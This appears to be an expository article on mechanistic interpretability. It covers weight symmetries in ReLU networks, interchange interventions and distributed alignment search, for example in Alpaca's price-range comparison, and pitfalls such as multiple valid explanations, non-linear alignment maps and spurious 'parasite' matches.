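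According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), networks with one hidden layer have no equivalents beyond reordering and scaling, provided that no two neurons switch on or off at the same boundary. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) defines a "minimal form" for these networks. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2019) shows that the weights of deeper networks can often be recovered up to order and scale, but that some of these networks have additional equivalents. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways these can arise.

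No fast method is likely to normalise every ReLU network so that any two computing the same function end up with the same weights. Such a method would make it fast to check whether two networks are equivalent, because an analyst could compare their normalised weights. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that this check is easy with one hidden layer but coNP-complete with two or more. A single input on which two networks disagree shows that they differ, but nobody knows an efficient way to prove, for every equivalent pair, that no such input exists.

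Many of these changes resemble the variation that compilers introduce.

| Change to a network | How to undo it | Similar change in a compiled program |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | Sort or pair them | Using different registers |
| Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Set its largest incoming weight to 1 | Writing a doubling as a shift |
| Splitting a neuron into copies | Merge the copies | Calculating a value twice |
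| Changing a head's query and key matrices together | Compare their product | Splitting one operation into two |
| Computing the same function by another method | No fast method for every case | Rare, since compilers mostly keep the algorithm |

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats the two products described earlier as the standard form of an attention head. The order of the heads within a layer doesn't matter either. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that rotary position encoding allows fewer changes to the separate matrices.

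The last row of the table shows the main difference between compiling and training. A compiler starts from one program, so undoing a limited set of rewrites usually reveals the algorithm. Training starts from random weights, and two runs can produce networks that calculate differently, as with the networks that leaned towards Clock or Pizza. An analyst who wants to know which algorithm a network uses should keep such differences, because a normalisation that removed them would also give insertion sort and merge sort the same form.

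If someone has deliberately disguised an algorithm, cryptographic theory rules out, under standard assumptions, a detector that always works.

### How an interchange intervention works

Normalisation helps researchers compare one set of weights with another. To compare a network with an algorithm written in words or code, they use interchange interventions, which *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduced for this purpose.

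The researcher first writes the algorithm as a set of variables. One example is the written method of adding two-digit numbers, which Mueller and colleagues tested on language models. Let T be the sum of the tens digits and U the sum of the units digits. The carry C is 1 if U is above 9 and 0 otherwise. The answer has T + C tens, and its last digit is the last digit of U.

The next step is to choose a part of the network that might hold one of these variables, such as a group of neurons that might hold C. The researcher then runs the network on two sums and copies that part's activations from the second run into the first. The same swap in the algorithm gives the prediction:

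| Input | T | U | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 + 45 | 7 | 13 | 1 | 83 |
| 21 + 16 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 37 |
| 38 + 45, with C from 21 + 16 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 73 |

If the chosen part holds the carry, the network should now output 73, which is the answer to neither sum. If it still outputs 83, the swap made no difference. If it outputs 37, the part probably held the whole answer rather than just the carry.

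The researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs and calculates the interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the outputs agree for every possible swap, the algorithm is a "causal abstraction" of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory, uses interchange accuracy to measure approximate matches.

An interchange accuracy of 50% may be no evidence of a match, because the network's output would agree with the algorithm's prediction about half the time even if the network ignored the swapped part. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 produce a carry, so two random sums have the same carry with probability 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. In those cases, the algorithm predicts that the swap will not change the output.

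A variable may also be spread over several neurons. Suppose the activations of two neurons are p and q, and the network stores the carry in p + q and another variable in p − q. The first input gives p = 3 and q = 1, and the second gives p = 3 and q = −3. Copying p from the second run into the first changes nothing, and copying q changes both the sum and the difference. To change the sum from 4 to 0 and keep the difference at 2, the researcher has to set p to 1 and q to −1.

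Replacing p and q with their sum and difference rotates the axes, apart from a change of scale. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, the method used in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to look for the carry. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts a rotation in small steps until as many swaps as possible give the predicted output.

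### A comparison algorithm in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied this search to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to answer "yes" if the amount was in the range and "no" otherwise. It was right 85% of the time. The researchers used only ranges that were $2.50 to $7.50 wide, because Alpaca made too many errors on others.

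They tested four algorithms that all solve the task. The first checks whether the amount is above the lower limit, stores the result as a yes-or-no variable, and then checks the upper limit. The second stores a separate result for each limit. The third calculates the midpoint of the range and compares the amount's distance from it with half the range's width. The fourth stores the whole range as a single variable.

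Suppose the first prompt asks whether $1.50 is between $2.50 and $7.50, and the second asks whether $9.50 is between $3.50 and $8.50. The right answer to both is "no". But $9.50 is above its lower limit and $1.50 isn't, so copying the result of the lower-limit check from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to "yes". Copying the second prompt's final answer would leave it at "no".

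Wu and colleagues improved the search so that it also learned how many dimensions each variable needs. They trained it on 20,000 examples, tested it on 1,000 others, and searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers. The table gives the best score found at any layer and position.

| Candidate algorithm | Interchange accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both limits | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
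| Midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Whole range | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The accuracy for the first two algorithms is at least as high as Alpaca's accuracy on the task, which is possible because a swap can sometimes correct an error. The first algorithm is a less detailed description of the second, so both can be correct. In the successful cases, each variable took up only 5–10% of the dimensions at its position.

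The comparison with the midpoint algorithm is less decisive than the scores make it look. A midpoint can take many values, so it may be harder to locate than a yes-or-no variable. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed search doesn't prove a variable is absent, because the network might store it in a form that no rotation can isolate.

Their further tests on Alpaca strengthen the positive result:

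| Test | Algorithm | Alpaca's accuracy | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price range not used in the search | Lower limit | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant sentences before the prompt | Both limits | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Answers "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | Both limits | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Only prompts that Alpaca answered correctly | Both limits | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Only prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly | Both limits | 0.00 | 0.71 |

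For the first row, the researchers searched for the variable using only the range $5.49 to $8.49, then tested it on $2.51 to $5.51. A direction that encoded only particular prices would probably have failed that test. The test with new answer words makes it unlikely that the search just found a direction for saying "yes".

As another control, the researchers ran the search on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B with random weights. This model got almost every question wrong, but the best interchange accuracy was still 69%, about the same as always giving the more common answer (66%). The search found directions that made the model output "yes" or "no" but didn't distinguish between them. It could also find directions for "dog" and "give". When the researchers repeated their other tests on this model, the accuracy dropped to 0%.

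### Several explanations for one network

Wu and colleagues write that perfect interchange accuracy would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". For example, two descriptions fit the counting network. Its first neuron counts the ones, but it can also be described as detecting whether at least one input is 1. Its second neuron is active only when both inputs are 1. Suppose an output above 0.5 means "true". Copying the second neuron's activation from (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0) gives an output of 1 − 2 = −1, which means "false". The rule "at least one but not both" also gives "false" under the same swap, and it agrees with the network on every other swap.

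Counting and "at least one but not both" are compatible, since the second description only ignores the difference between one and two. But in the small XOR network from the first section, Méloux and colleagues found explanations that contradict each other. They tested two candidates from a list of 56 logical formulas for XOR. Together, these fitted the network in 159 ways, each assigning the variables differently to neurons and their activations.

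They also tried the opposite order, finding circuits first and then interpreting them. They removed parts of the network in every possible combination, and 85 of the resulting circuits still computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, an average of about 536 each.

Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the two hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for candidate algorithms rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the improvement levelled off after four gates.

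These striking counts come from XOR, which is an unusually weak test. Apart from added noise, the network has only four distinct inputs, so a yes-or-no variable can have only 2⁴ = 16 patterns of values. Many neurons will fit one of these patterns by chance, whereas a wrong cipher has almost no chance of producing a matching 128-bit output. Many of the explanations also describe the same algorithm and differ only in where they place it in the network.

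The problem also occurs beyond logic gates. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones.

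Networks with the same behaviour can also differ in how many units carry a variable. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units they could swap to get the predicted answer more than 90% of the time. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Reordering a network's units can't change the size of this set, so the networks aren't all reordered copies of one another.

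Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. For some purposes, it may be enough that the explanation predicts the network's behaviour or helps someone control it. An engineer who wants to change Alpaca's answers can use a direction that reliably changes them, even if another description fits equally well. Someone who wants to infer which inputs will make a network fail needs more than a match on the tested inputs, because two algorithms that agree on those inputs may fail on different new ones.

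### Matching an untrained network

An alignment map translates between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. In the Alpaca study, the map was a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves that task.

The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, and that different inputs always produce different activations. Every output must be reachable from every layer, and the network must have enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are usually reasonable for real networks.

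The addition example shows roughly why the theorem holds. If every sum produces different activations, a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table. It converts the activations for 38 + 45 into T = 7, U = 13 and C = 1. When the researcher changes C to 0, the map converts the new values into activations for which the network outputs 73, perhaps ones very close to those for 70 + 3. The swap therefore gives the predicted answer even if the network never uses a carry.

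Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used small reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, as in the sentence about Mary, John and the apple. The candidate algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names.

Models with random weights, which can't do the task, reached 100% interchange accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the network solves the task. With rotations, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved during training roughly as the model's accuracy on the task did.

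A more flexible map can also hide real differences between layers. In another task, comparing pairs of inputs, rotations matched two candidate algorithms well in the first layers of a small network but much less well in the third. The difference disappeared with the flexible maps. A third candidate stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the flexible ones were too small. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that every search will succeed.

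### What makes a match more convincing

The most obvious reply is to restrict the map, for example to rotations. A rotation can select a direction in the activations but can't itself calculate a carry from two numbers. If a rotation finds the carry, the network must already have separated sums with a carry from those without one.

Rotations may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks with clearly nonlinear representations, but says that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored this way in a pre-trained large language model. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations, but see no principled way to choose a map otherwise.

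Even a linear map can produce a false match. Suppose one activation, d, is 1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without one, but no later layer uses it. Another activation, s, is 0 for every ordinary sum. The network adds 10 to its answer if something pushes s above 0.5, and subtracts 10 if something pushes s below −0.5.

For 38 + 45, d = 1 and s = 0, so d + s = 1 and d − s = 1. For 21 + 16, d + s = −1. Copying this value of d + s into the first input while keeping d − s at 1 gives d = 0 and s = −1. The answer falls from 83 to 73, as the carry algorithm predicts. The reverse swap raises 37 to 47, which also matches the algorithm. The rotation has connected d, which has no effect on the network's answer, to s, which can change the answer but is normally inactive.

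Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Rotations alone had located the carry poorly. When the researchers also allowed the map to stretch and skew two of the rotated directions, interchange accuracy on new sums was clearly higher. But sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, while moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10.

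The researchers then removed both directions from the model's activations. Accuracy on ordinary sums was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of directions. The model could therefore add almost as well without the supposed carry variable. This is strong evidence against the match, though language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The researchers could also use the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying.

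In a deliberately absurd test, researchers matched Pythia-1B to a rule that gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". The model doesn't follow this rule, but the swaps still worked. When the researchers instead looked for the ordinary singular-plural distinction, the inputs were already in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

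Running the same search on an untrained network shows how much of a score comes from the search itself. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* included this control and found higher scores in very wide random networks. The problem extends beyond interchange interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard methods appeared to find responses to social emotions in a dead fish. It reports that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of random networks, and recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives.

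Testing on new inputs can show that a map has memorised its training examples. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible maps did poorly. The Alpaca match still held with new price ranges and new answer words. This test would have missed the false carry in Llama-3.1-8B, because that match also worked on new sums, but removing the supposed variable exposed it.

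A search can also fail on the examples used to tune it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry in two versions of a model that added four-digit numbers. Swaps gave the exact predicted answer in only 3.1% and 9.4% of the tuning examples, and in 1.6% and 12.5% of new ones. These low scores don't support the carry algorithm, but the model might still store a carry elsewhere or in another form.

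The number of tests matters when a claim depends on passing a threshold. He and colleagues considered claims that a small set of attention heads carries an answer in more than a given share of prompts. They set each threshold half a percentage point above the true share, so the claims were false. Estimating the share from 100 prompts still led to a false claim 38% of the time, and using 2,000 prompts reduced this only to 16%. Trying many sets of heads makes such errors more likely, because the best result may be due to chance.

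Their alternative is to keep making swaps until the evidence is strong enough to limit the risk of a false claim to 5%. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, this method confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps for each. For recalling a country's capital, they showed that one model needed exactly two heads and two related models needed exactly three. These results establish how many heads can carry the answer, but not which algorithm the heads use to find it.
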